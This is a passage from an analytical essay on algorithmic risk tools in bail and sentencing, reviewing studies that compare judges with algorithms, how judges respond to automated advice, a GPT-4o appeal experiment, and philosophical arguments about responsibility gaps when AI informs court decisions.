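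A simple algorithm may be enough to beat judges at this task. In a separate set of bail cases, *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) compared a simple points score with a complex machine-learning model and with 23 judges who had each handled at least 1,000 cases. The score did almost exactly as well as the model, and both did better than nearly every judge. Under one version of the rule, half as many defendants would have had to pay bail, while the rate of missed court dates would have risen only from 13.3 to 13.6 per cent. Some judges released more than 90 per cent of defendants and others about half, so a defendant's chances of release depended heavily on who heard the case.

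The researchers calculated these gains using rules they had fitted to the cases in question, and they assumed that judges would always follow those rules. A court that buys a tool can't count on the tool being fitted to its own cases or on its judges always following it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that, in a Wisconsin trial, the Public Safety Assessment misclassified more defendants than the judges did, and its recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions.

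Another objection to the New York result is that the judges may have predicted well but disagreed with the researchers about whom it is worth detaining. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) presents a test that allows for such disagreement. Suppose a judge releases one group of young men, 40 per cent of whom miss court, and detains another group, of whom at most 25 per cent would have missed court if released. If her predictions were accurate, she would be knowingly detaining the safer group and releasing the riskier one. Neither her view of how harmful detention is nor anything she knows about the men that the data do not record could explain that.

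Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the same New York data. At least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear. Counting rearrests as well raised the figure to at least 64 per cent. The true shares may be higher, because a judge who passes the test may still predict badly. The judges who failed it treated the safest and the riskiest defendants as more alike in risk than they were.

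Rambachan and Ludwig divided defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. Each judge's largest errors fell in the bottom two or top two bands, and the test detected no errors by any judge in the middle six. Nobody has shown that the same is true of sentencing. If it is, a tool would help Hollis most with defendants at the lowest and highest risk. Webb's 8 would fall in the middle six bands, just below the top two.

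Replacing the judges altogether had less certain results. Even compared with judges who made systematic mistakes, a statistical rule did no better, or did worse, under a middle range of assumptions about how bad it is to detain someone needlessly. It did better under most other assumptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a clearer gain when the rule makes only the decisions that judges systematically get wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some judges do better than an algorithm's recommendations.

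The test's weak point is that it must assume that only certain recorded facts, such as race and age, affect how much a judge minds detaining someone. If a judge is reluctant to jail parents of young children, and these parents also miss court more often, the test could misclassify her compassion as a bad prediction. The New York findings also come from one city, before the 2019 bail reform, and from overlapping groups of researchers. They are good evidence that some judges make avoidable errors about bail, but much weaker evidence that any given tool a court buys will predict better than its judges.

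### Laypeople against COMPAS

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of missing outcomes by giving people and an algorithm the same past cases, in which researchers already know who reoffended. For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online with little or no experience of criminal justice and asked them to predict, from short descriptions of defendants, whether each would reoffend. COMPAS was no more accurate than these participants. COMPAS can draw on 137 pieces of information about a person, but Dressel and Farid matched its accuracy with only two, age and the number of previous convictions.

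*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), by Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues, found people considerably less accurate than Dressel and Farid had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trace the difference to feedback. Dressel and Farid told participants immediately after each prediction whether it was right, and human accuracy was considerably worse in studies that did not, including Lin and colleagues'. Hollis gets none of this feedback, which can soon teach someone how common reoffending is in the sample and which clues to trust.

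Besides feedback, these participants had the advantage of seeing a few relevant facts in the same form each time, while Hollis has to pick them out from police reports, victims' statements and the way Webb behaves in court. But participants couldn't notice anything important that the summary left out, and noticing such things is the main advantage a judge could have over a formula. We therefore can't tell from the laboratory studies how Hollis would compare with COMPAS.

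Dressel and Farid's other result, that a model using only two facts predicts as well as COMPAS, does not depend on how well people predict. They thought it cast doubt on predicting reoffending by algorithm at all. Ludwig and Mullainathan instead blame poor construction, and argue that a faulty algorithm is easier to fix than a faulty judge. The New York results give them some support, but courts using a poorly built tool do not benefit from the possibility of a better one.

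### When would an algorithm be good enough?

Even if the tool were clearly more accurate than the judge, that would not show it was the better predictor to use. Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, compares risk tools with Covid tests. A false positive that keeps a healthy person at home does less harm than a false negative that lets an infected person go to work, so a less accurate test can be better if it produces fewer false negatives.

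Suppose again that the tool is right about seventy of a hundred defendants and Hollis about sixty. Hollis might wrongly predict that ten men will reoffend and that thirty will not, while the tool might wrongly predict that twenty will and that ten will not. If a prediction of reoffending adds a year to the sentence and the court follows the tool, ten more men would serve an extra year for crimes they would never have committed, but the court would identify twenty more men who were going to reoffend. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious their crimes would be and how bad a needless year in prison is.

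It also depends on what the men deserve. Many theories of punishment set an upper limit on the sentence for each crime, whatever the offender's risk. If Webb's burglary deserves three and a half years at most, four years would wrong him even if the tool's assessment of him was right. Ryberg concludes that we can't yet say when an algorithm's risk assessments are good enough to replace a person's, because that requires a theory of how severely to punish, and no existing theory is precise enough.

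The difficulty is greater for an algorithm that recommends the sentence itself, since no later event can show which sentence was right. Requiring the algorithm to give the same sentences as human judges could penalize it for avoiding their biases. Ryberg imagines a judge who gives eight months because of some bias, when she would otherwise have given six. An algorithm that recommended six would be right but would not meet the requirement.

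Judges' sentences are a poor standard in other ways. Over four years, one Nebraska judge gave drug offenders prison terms twice as long as a colleague gave in similar cases. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study that found Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

The legal scholar Vincent Chiao has proposed using an algorithm to reduce such differences. It would learn from past sentences and tell each judge what she and her colleagues have usually given in similar cases, leaving her free to depart from it. Sentences would probably move closer to the average, but Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that this is necessarily an improvement. Suppose judges give between two and six years for a certain kind of burglary, with an average of four, and the offenders deserve two and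 a half. If the algorithm narrows the range to between three and a half and four and a half, the sentences become more equal, but every offender gets at least a year too much. Offenders who would have received two or three years are worse off, though those who would have received six are better off. The example is realistic, since most theorists who have written on the matter think that current sentences are too severe for many crimes.

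In New York, the model that imitated the judges improved on their decisions when checked against what defendants did, but no similar check exists for an average sentence.

Ryberg suggests that we can compare an algorithm with a judge only when the algorithm's answers are plainly absurd, such as a life sentence for every offender. This seems too pessimistic. We don't need a complete theory of punishment to know that a football result should not affect a sentence, and an algorithm that never receives the result can't respond to it. Researchers could also change an irrelevant detail in a case file and see whether the judge or the algorithm changes the sentence. Such tests can reveal particular faults in either, but not whether Webb should serve three years or four. Even if the algorithm only advises, and its advice moves Hollis from three years to four, we need to know which sentence is better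 before we can say that the advice helped her.

### Language models as judges

Unlike a risk tool, a language model can work through legal arguments and give reasons for its decision. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges were swayed by sympathy but showed little sign of following precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried changing GPT-4o's instructions but could not get it to decide more like the judges.

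The experiment measured what influenced the decisions, and it concerned an appeal against a conviction rather than the length of a sentence. It also tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. Someone who thinks appeal judges should apply the law regardless of who benefits may well prefer GPT-4o's pattern. At sentencing, the same pattern could be a fault, because what makes a defendant sympathetic may also be a good reason for mercy, so ignoring it does not necessarily make a judge more accurate.

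## What do judges do with the algorithm's advice?

An accurate tool does not help a court if its judges ignore it, and it may leave the court worse off if they follow it mainly when it is wrong. Most research on how judges respond to these tools comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and on what terms. The main evidence about sentencing comes from Virginia.

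### Too much trust, too little, or trust when it suits

Two widely cited reviews, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) and by Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012), describe two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the excessive trust in automated advice that the EU's AI Act warns about. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice even though other information would have shown it was wrong. Judge Hollis would make this error if she still added a year to Webb's sentence for his score of 8 after learning of a mistaken arrest on his record. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The tool does not analyze letters, so Hollis would make this error if a defendant's score of 2 led her to skim his file and miss a threatening letter to his former partner.

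A judge who follows wrong advice is not necessarily showing automation bias, because even a judge who gives a score only the weight it deserves will sometimes be misled. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload and individual thinking styles affect how people respond to automated advice, so a judge may be more prone to the bias when the caseload is heavy.

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believed or wanted. A judge who thinks Webb looks dangerous might cite his score of 8 in court, but find reasons to disregard a 3 for another man she distrusts. She would appear independent because she often overrode the tool, but she would be using it only to support her first impressions. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions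 in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They found no automation bias. In one experiment, participants followed a prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants in a later experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm had made them wary.

Other people distrust algorithms in general, or stop trusting one after seeing it make a bad mistake. A judge with this attitude also overrides the algorithm often, but for a different reason. We therefore can't tell from the number of overrides whether a judge is independent, prejudiced or stubborn.

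### Experiments with risk scores

People in laboratory experiments mostly keep to their own predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi (2019) on bail decisions, in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This figure understates the advice's influence, because it includes cases where participants already agreed with the algorithm. If they had disagreed with it in, for example, 30 cases out of 100, seven changes would mean that they gave way in almost a quarter of those 30.

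Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested whether such changes improve people's predictions. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), participants who saw the algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but considerably less accurately than if they had copied the algorithm every time. For high-risk defendants, the advice also had different effects depending on the defendant's race, so even a tool with no racial bias of its own may not affect everyone's case in the same way.

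Unlike these participants, a judge has a professional reputation to protect and a defendant in front of her. She also usually has years of experience, which might make her more confident in rejecting a score.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how Virginia's judges used the tool that the state introduced to divert low-risk offenders from prison. The scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter sentences for people with low ones. But the judges often departed from the recommendations, and the tool's influence declined over time. If the judges had been getting into the habit of deferring to it, its influence should have grown.

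Stevenson and Doleac found that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict when judges would depart from the tool's advice. Judges were particularly lenient towards young offenders. This leniency may not have been an error, since a judge who thinks young people are less to blame can override the recommendation without disputing the prediction behind it.

By contrast, judges tended to give Black offenders longer sentences than the advice alone would explain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. Judges may also have responded to facts about the cases that the data left out. Whatever the cause, requiring a human to make the final decision protects judges' discretion to be harsher to Black offenders as well as their discretion to show mercy to the young.

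### The trial in Dane County

Comparing courts before and after they adopt a tool is a weak test, because laws, judges and crime rates may change at the same time. A randomised trial avoids this problem. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe to be the first such trial of how risk scores affect real judicial decisions. It took place at first bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. At these hearings, judicial officers called commissioners choose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release.

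The court numbered cases in order of arrival, and the commissioner received a printout from the Public Safety Assessment only in even-numbered cases. The printout gave the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record. The interim data cover 1,891 cases. Staff calculated a recommendation even when the commissioner would not see it, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses these recommendations to compare the two groups. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

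| | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Commissioner's decision matched the tool's | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Commissioner set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Commissioners matched the tool's advice in three cases out of four when they had seen it, and in 70 per cent of cases when they had not, because many cases are easy. Most of the agreement therefore does not show deference. Seeing the advice raised the rate of agreement by under six percentage points, which removed a little less than a fifth of the disagreements. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had received, but in these data it is the rate of agreement among commissioners who had not seen the advice.

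Commissioners agreed with the tool more often when they had its printout. When it recommended cash bail, they set cash bail in 43 per cent of cases without the printout and 52 per cent with it. When it recommended a signature bond, they agreed in 85 per cent of cases without the printout and 89 per cent with it. The two increases largely offset each other, so the overall use of cash bail barely changed.

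To find out whether the advice made decisions more accurate, the researchers counted a decision as correct if the commissioner gave a signature bond to someone who would cause no trouble on those terms, or set cash bail for someone who would. They could not observe how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment let them estimate the change in accuracy anyway. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 defendants would behave well on a signature bond, and that commissioners give signature bonds to 550 of those 700 without the advice and 560 with it. The number who face bail needlessly then falls from 150 to 140. In practice the researchers don't know the total that is 700 in this example, but it should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when they subtract one group's result from the other's, and they still find the improvement of ten.

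In the real data, the advice brought no significant improvement. Commissioners made wrong decisions about as often with it as without it, and they showed no particular skill at choosing which recommendations to override. The tool alone would have done worse than the commissioners, mainly because it would have set cash bail needlessly. A large language model from 2024 or earlier also did worse than they did.

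Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the results of the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The advice had its clearest effect on some of the higher-risk defendants. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58 per cent received signature bonds when the commissioner decided without the printout and 45 per cent when the commissioner had it. Yet the share of all defendants accused of new crimes was almost the same in the two groups, at 27 and 28 per cent. Missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

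Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely explanations. First, the tool was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court did so only slightly more often than those with low scores. Second, the commissioner's bail decision seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If the second explanation is right, even perfect advice could have prevented few crimes, so the trial is a poor test of how much a good tool could help judges with decisions that have more effect.

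The Associated Press (2019) reported a hearing in the same court that suggests the advice made a difference in close cases. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The commissioner, Brian Asmus, heard the lawyers argue about bail, called the case "a close call" and said he would go along with the tool, which meant a signature bond. It would be unfair to call this rubber-stamping, because Asmus had weighed the case and found the reasons almost balanced, but the tool's recommendation still determined whether the man had to pay to go home.

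### When does an override help?

When a judge overrides an algorithm's yes-or-no prediction, she corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. Suppose an algorithm is right in 720 of 1,000 cases, and a judge overrides 200 of the 1,000 predictions at random. She would turn about 144 right answers (72 per cent of the 200) into wrong ones and about 56 wrong answers into right ones. The number of correct decisions would fall from 720 to about 632.

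The same calculation works for any judge. If she overrides *n* cases and a share *p* of her overrides are right, she gains *np* correct decisions and loses *n*(1 − *p*). The net change is

*np* − *n*(1 − *p*) = *n*(2*p* − 1),

which is positive only if *p* is more than one half. A judge who picks cases at random has a *p* of 0.28 here, because that is how often the algorithm is wrong. To improve on the algorithm, she has to find its mistakes nearly twice as often as chance would. If 120 of her 200 overrides were right, she would correct 120 answers and spoil 80, and the total would rise to 760.

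This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a court thinks that detaining someone needlessly is twice as bad as releasing someone who goes on to offend, a judge who overrides recommendations to detain does more good than harm as long as more than a third of those overrides are right. A lenient judge may therefore reduce the number of correct predictions and still make defensible decisions. A fair comparison between judges and an algorithm has to separate such leniency from poor prediction.

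### Nine judges in ten

Angelova and colleagues made such a comparison in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges heard between 2016 and 2020. The judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and did so in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released or offered affordable terms to more than half of those it recommended detaining. But they did pay attention to it. The share of defendants who went free dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention.

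The researchers compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that differences in leniency would not affect the comparison. For a judge who released 85 per cent, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 85 per cent with the lowest scores. Cases were assigned almost at random, as in the New York bail study, so the researchers could use the records of more lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

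About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release, although this figure has a wide margin of error. The overall figures also show that the judges, on the whole, detained safer people than they released. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 per cent missed court or faced a new arrest, whereas the researchers estimate that only 14.7 per cent would have done so if the judges had released everyone.

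The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. This seems to have been more than luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, but apparently differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the others to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant was accused of committing a violent crime while on release. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, while years of experience made no clear difference.

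Hollis might believe that she is one of the 10 per cent, but she gets so little feedback on her decisions that her confidence is weak evidence that more than half of her overrides are right.

### How both results can be true

Commissioners in Dane County did better than the tool, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse. These results are compatible because the tools, hearings and comparisons all differed.

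The city had developed its algorithm using data on its own defendants and updated it several times. Its scores predicted misconduct almost as well as more sophisticated machine-learning models did. Dane County used a general tool that gave the commissioners little information about which defendants there were risky. Overriding a weak tool sacrifices less accuracy, and a judge needs less skill to improve on it.

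Commissioners in Dane County also had more information. They read the police account and heard lawyers argue. In the city, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. A judge in that position has less chance to learn facts that the algorithm doesn't use.

The way each study compared the algorithm with judges may matter as much as either of these. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm exactly as lenient as each judge, so it could outperform the judge only by ranking defendants better. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* tested the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations as they stood, and the tool recommended cash bail far more often than commissioners set it. Most defendants would have stayed out of trouble, so this severity alone produced many needless bail recommendations.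 A tool that ranks people well can still give bad advice if officials set its threshold too low.

Angelova and colleagues also didn't measure the effect of giving judges the advice, which the Dane County study did. Every judge in the city had it, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without it. They may have done better with the advice but still worse than the algorithm alone, like the participants in Green and Chen's experiment.

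Neither study's findings transfer easily to sentencing, where judges have legitimate aims besides preventing misconduct. An override that looks like a bad prediction may instead reflect one of those aims.

### People and AI in other fields

Like judges, other people often gain little from AI advice. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Working together tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse.

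This pattern makes sense if people who are good at a task are also good at judging when advice about it is wrong. It also supports Green's objection to asking officials to correct a tool that predicts better than they do. But the average combines very different tasks, and most of the experiments did not give participants the kind of private information that helped the best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study.

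Studies of professionals at work have found broadly similar results, with exceptions. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and another study in which many doctors who departed from guidelines on a heart condition chose no better than at random. Receiving an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' accuracy on average only when they also had contextual information about the patient. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

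### Does the fear of rubber-stamping fit the evidence?

Researchers have found so far that judges often depart from the recommendations of risk tools and, in Virginia, increasingly so. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and that the tools have had modest effects at most. They cite Jodi Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 review of 22 studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending where courts used the tools. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so these reductions are uncertain.

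Averages can hide large differences in how often individual judges defer. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 per cent of judges followed fewer than 40 per cent of bail recommendations to release a defendant, while 22 per cent followed more than 70 per cent. Judges who followed the recommendations often released over three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Whatever their reasons, the judges who deferred more kept more people out of jail with no visible harm to public safety, so too little deference did more harm in these courts than too much.

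Judges also took advice from people long before they got it from computers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A risk score could make such a judge's decision more independent if it led her to question that recommendation. One reason judges seldom defer to algorithms may be that they defer to someone else.

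Judges would have reason to override more accurate tools less often. Suppose an algorithm were right in 950 of 1,000 cases and wrong in fifty. A judge who overrode 18 per cent of its predictions, as judges did in the mid-Atlantic city, would make 180 overrides. Even if she caught all fifty mistakes, she would also overturn 130 correct predictions. She would reduce errors only if she overrode fewer than a hundred predictions and chose them extremely well, so a sensible judge would agree with the algorithm nearly all the time.

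In ordinary cases, her decisions would look the same to an appeal court as those of a judge who had stopped reading the files. They would differ only in the rare case where the tool was wrong and the file showed it. A court could test for this by occasionally giving judges practice cases with planted errors and seeing who noticed. Even judges who read the files may not stay alert for long to a mistake that occurs once in twenty cases, especially with a full list of hearings. The fear of rubber-stamping is mostly mistaken about the tools courts have used so far, but it becomes more reasonable as the tools improve, because judges will then have good reason to stop looking for errors, even though a few defendants will still need those errors to be found.

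## Does the use of AI leave no one responsible?

In a responsibility gap, it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers first described the problem for machines that act on their own, such as robots and weapons. It may also arise in sentencing, even though a judge signs every sentence. If Webb spends a needless year in prison, everyone knows that Judge Hollis sent him there, but her signature shows only that she had the authority to decide. She may have a good excuse, and so may everyone who built, bought or ran the tool.

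### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how we assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do in normal use, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, we blame a man who burns his house down with a candle, but if the candle explodes, we blame its maker.

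Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The error was also not a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

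In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could be charged with the war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and they cannot control what it decides after learning from experience. The commander took a risk by sending it out, as an officer does when ordering long-range artillery fire. But the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for its choices. The weapon itself could be responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks we can punish only something that can suffer.

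Together, Matthias and Sparrow give an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it (control).
2. We can fairly hold her responsible only if she knew, or could have foreseen, what might happen (knowledge).
3. The people who design a learning system cannot foresee what it will do once it has adapted to its surroundings (knowledge).
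4. The people who operate it do not control its particular decisions (control).
5. The system cannot be responsible itself.
6. Therefore, when such a system does harm and nobody has been negligent, no one is responsible.

Control and knowledge are closely linked here, because an operator can control a machine only if she knows roughly how it will respond.

A harm for which no one is responsible leaves a responsibility gap only if there is some reason why someone ought to be responsible. Matthias describes a case with no such gap, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, no one is responsible, and society simply bears the loss. In war, Sparrow argues, someone ought to be responsible because killing enemies without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin, and because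 their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. He concludes that using weapons that kill without anyone being responsible would be unethical. A similar reason applies to punishment, because a state that imprisons people owes them someone who will answer for that decision.

Matthias does not call for a ban on learning machines. He thinks that we can't do without them, and that morality and law will have to adapt to the responsibility gap.

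### When a system advises and a judge signs

The obvious remedy is to have a human check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. The software is meant for places without an expert, and if every machine could have an expert to check it, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Courts are a counterexample, because they already have judges and buy risk tools in the hope of improving the judges' decisions.

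He also says that a human can't supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over her, such as a car's navigation computer, which is more troubling for Hollis. If a tool draws on the records of thousands of defendants, she may be unable to tell whether an 8 is right. But she also has an advantage over the tool, because she has heard Webb's lawyer and read letters that it never received.

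Sparrow expected that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for some years, but he noticed that a version of it would remain. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marking other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the icons. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icons are wrong. Hollis is in much the same position with Webb's score, except that she can adjourn the hearing and ask questions.

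The argument for a gap needs changing to fit Hollis's case. She controls the decision that does the harm, since a score of 8 keeps nobody in prison until she acts on it. Most current tools also don't learn while in use, and the developers of a simple points system like the Public Safety Assessment can work out in advance what score any defendant will get. Someone is therefore formally responsible, and the question is whether that person meets the control and knowledge conditions. Hollis meets the control condition as long as her decision responds to reasons. The knowledge condition is harder to meet, because neither she nor the developers could foresee that the score would be wrong about Webb.

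She did know that about 45 in every 100 men with a score of 8 are not rearrested. Matthias thinks such statistics don't answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee against errors. But if a judge had to foresee the particular error, she would hardly ever be responsible for a mistaken prediction, even one she had made by herself. It seems more reasonable to ask whether she knew what kind of error could happen and roughly how often.

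### What could be missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of at least four gaps, and that systems which don't learn can also cause them. Each has a counterpart in sentencing:

- In a culpability gap, nobody is blameworthy because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Suppose a flaw in old police records makes a tool overrate young burglars. The developers tested it carefully without finding the flaw, the court studied the tests, and Hollis used the tool as instructed. Webb still gets a year too much.
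- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain to others the reasons for what they did. Hollis's inability to tell Webb why he scored an 8 is an example.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, often because power has moved to technical experts in private companies. A journalist asks why an 8 counts as high risk, and the court replies that the company chose the cut-off.
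- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. Court managers measure how much time the tool saves, and nobody checks how often it is wrong.

Both accountability gaps concern explanations, so Shoemaker would class them under answerability. Only the culpability gap is about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that better software or new liability laws alone could close all four gaps. They propose meaningful human control, which requires designers to align the whole system, including the people in it, with the relevant human reasons and capacities.

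*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher 2016) describes a further gap, between people's desire for retribution and the absence of anyone who deserves it. People who suffer harm tend to look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish. Danaher expects robots to cause more and more harm without being blameworthy themselves, so often no one will deserve the punishment that people want. He suggests that this gap is much harder to fill than the gaps in legal liability that others had discussed. That seems right, since a state fund could compensate Webb for his lost year but couldn't deserve punishment for it.

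In the courts, the desire for retribution is likely to be strongest when someone commits a serious crime after being released. Suppose Hollis gives probation to a man with a score of 2, and he kills a neighbour. The public will want somebody punished. A robot accident might leave people with nobody to blame, but here they can blame Hollis, whether or not she deserves it.

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2020) replies with a debunking argument, an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining how people come to hold it. He argues that our retributive intuitions can't justify retributive blame. If he is right, wanting a culprit doesn't by itself entitle the neighbour's family to one. But they will still want one, so the mismatch Danaher describes would remain a practical problem for the court.

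### Is anyone really missing?

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) deny that a lack of control creates a responsibility gap. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car at that moment but is still responsible because they chose to take the risk. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon may not know when or where it will kill civilians, but knows, or ought to know, that it could. According to Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar point by distinguishing control over a harm from control over the risk of it. A commander who can't control whether the weapon kills civilians may still control the risk that it will.

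Lauwaert and Oimann's denial of a responsibility gap is limited, because they accept that one may exist when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. They call a person morally responsible if that person is a rightful candidate for punishment or reward, whether or not either follows.

By that standard, Hollis is clearly responsible for Webb's extra year. But the comparison with the driver does not show that she deserves blame. The driver could have taken a bus, while Hollis has to impose some sentence, and each of her options risks either a needless year in prison or a burglary that prison would have prevented. If she weighed those risks well, she did nothing wrong, though she can still be asked to explain herself. The officials who bought the tool are more like the driver, since they could have managed without it.

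Another of Lauwaert and Oimann's examples is closer to Hollis's position. A soldier authorises a drone to fire after it reports finding a terror suspect, but because of a manufacturing fault it has found the wrong man. Lauwaert and Oimann think most people would hold the soldier responsible, but less so than if he had shot the man with a pistol, because the mistaken information came from the drone.

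If the soldier's responsibility shrinks, some responsibility may seem to be missing. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer allow for such gaps, in which some people are accountable but less so than the harm seems to call for. They still argue that our everyday ideas of accountability are robust enough to cope with the new technology. Everyday judgments support them here. When a nurse's small slip kills a patient, we don't assume that someone else must be guilty of whatever the nurse is not. Likewise, if Hollis made a small mistake and Webb lost a year, the mismatch between the mistake and the harm is not itself a gap in responsibility.

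Peter Königs and some other philosophers raise a different objection, that responsibility gaps need not be a problem even if they exist. A few of them even welcome some gaps. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, divides the idea of a gap into an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but nobody calls this a gap, because we don't expect anyone to be.

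Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to think there is a need in the case of AI. If people can count on escaping blame, they have less incentive to be careful. Victims are less likely to receive compensation. People may also lose confidence that anyone can understand a wrong and put it right. The point about compensation is weak, since a state can compensate Webb without proving fault. The point about incentives is stronger. A true culpability gap arises only when everyone has a legitimate excuse, and blaming careful people is a poor way to make them careful, but outsiders often can't tell a true excuse from a convenient one. If a company can always say that nobody could have known, it has less reason to find out. Königs's position is therefore more convincing for a single faultless error than for a court system in which such excuses have become routine.

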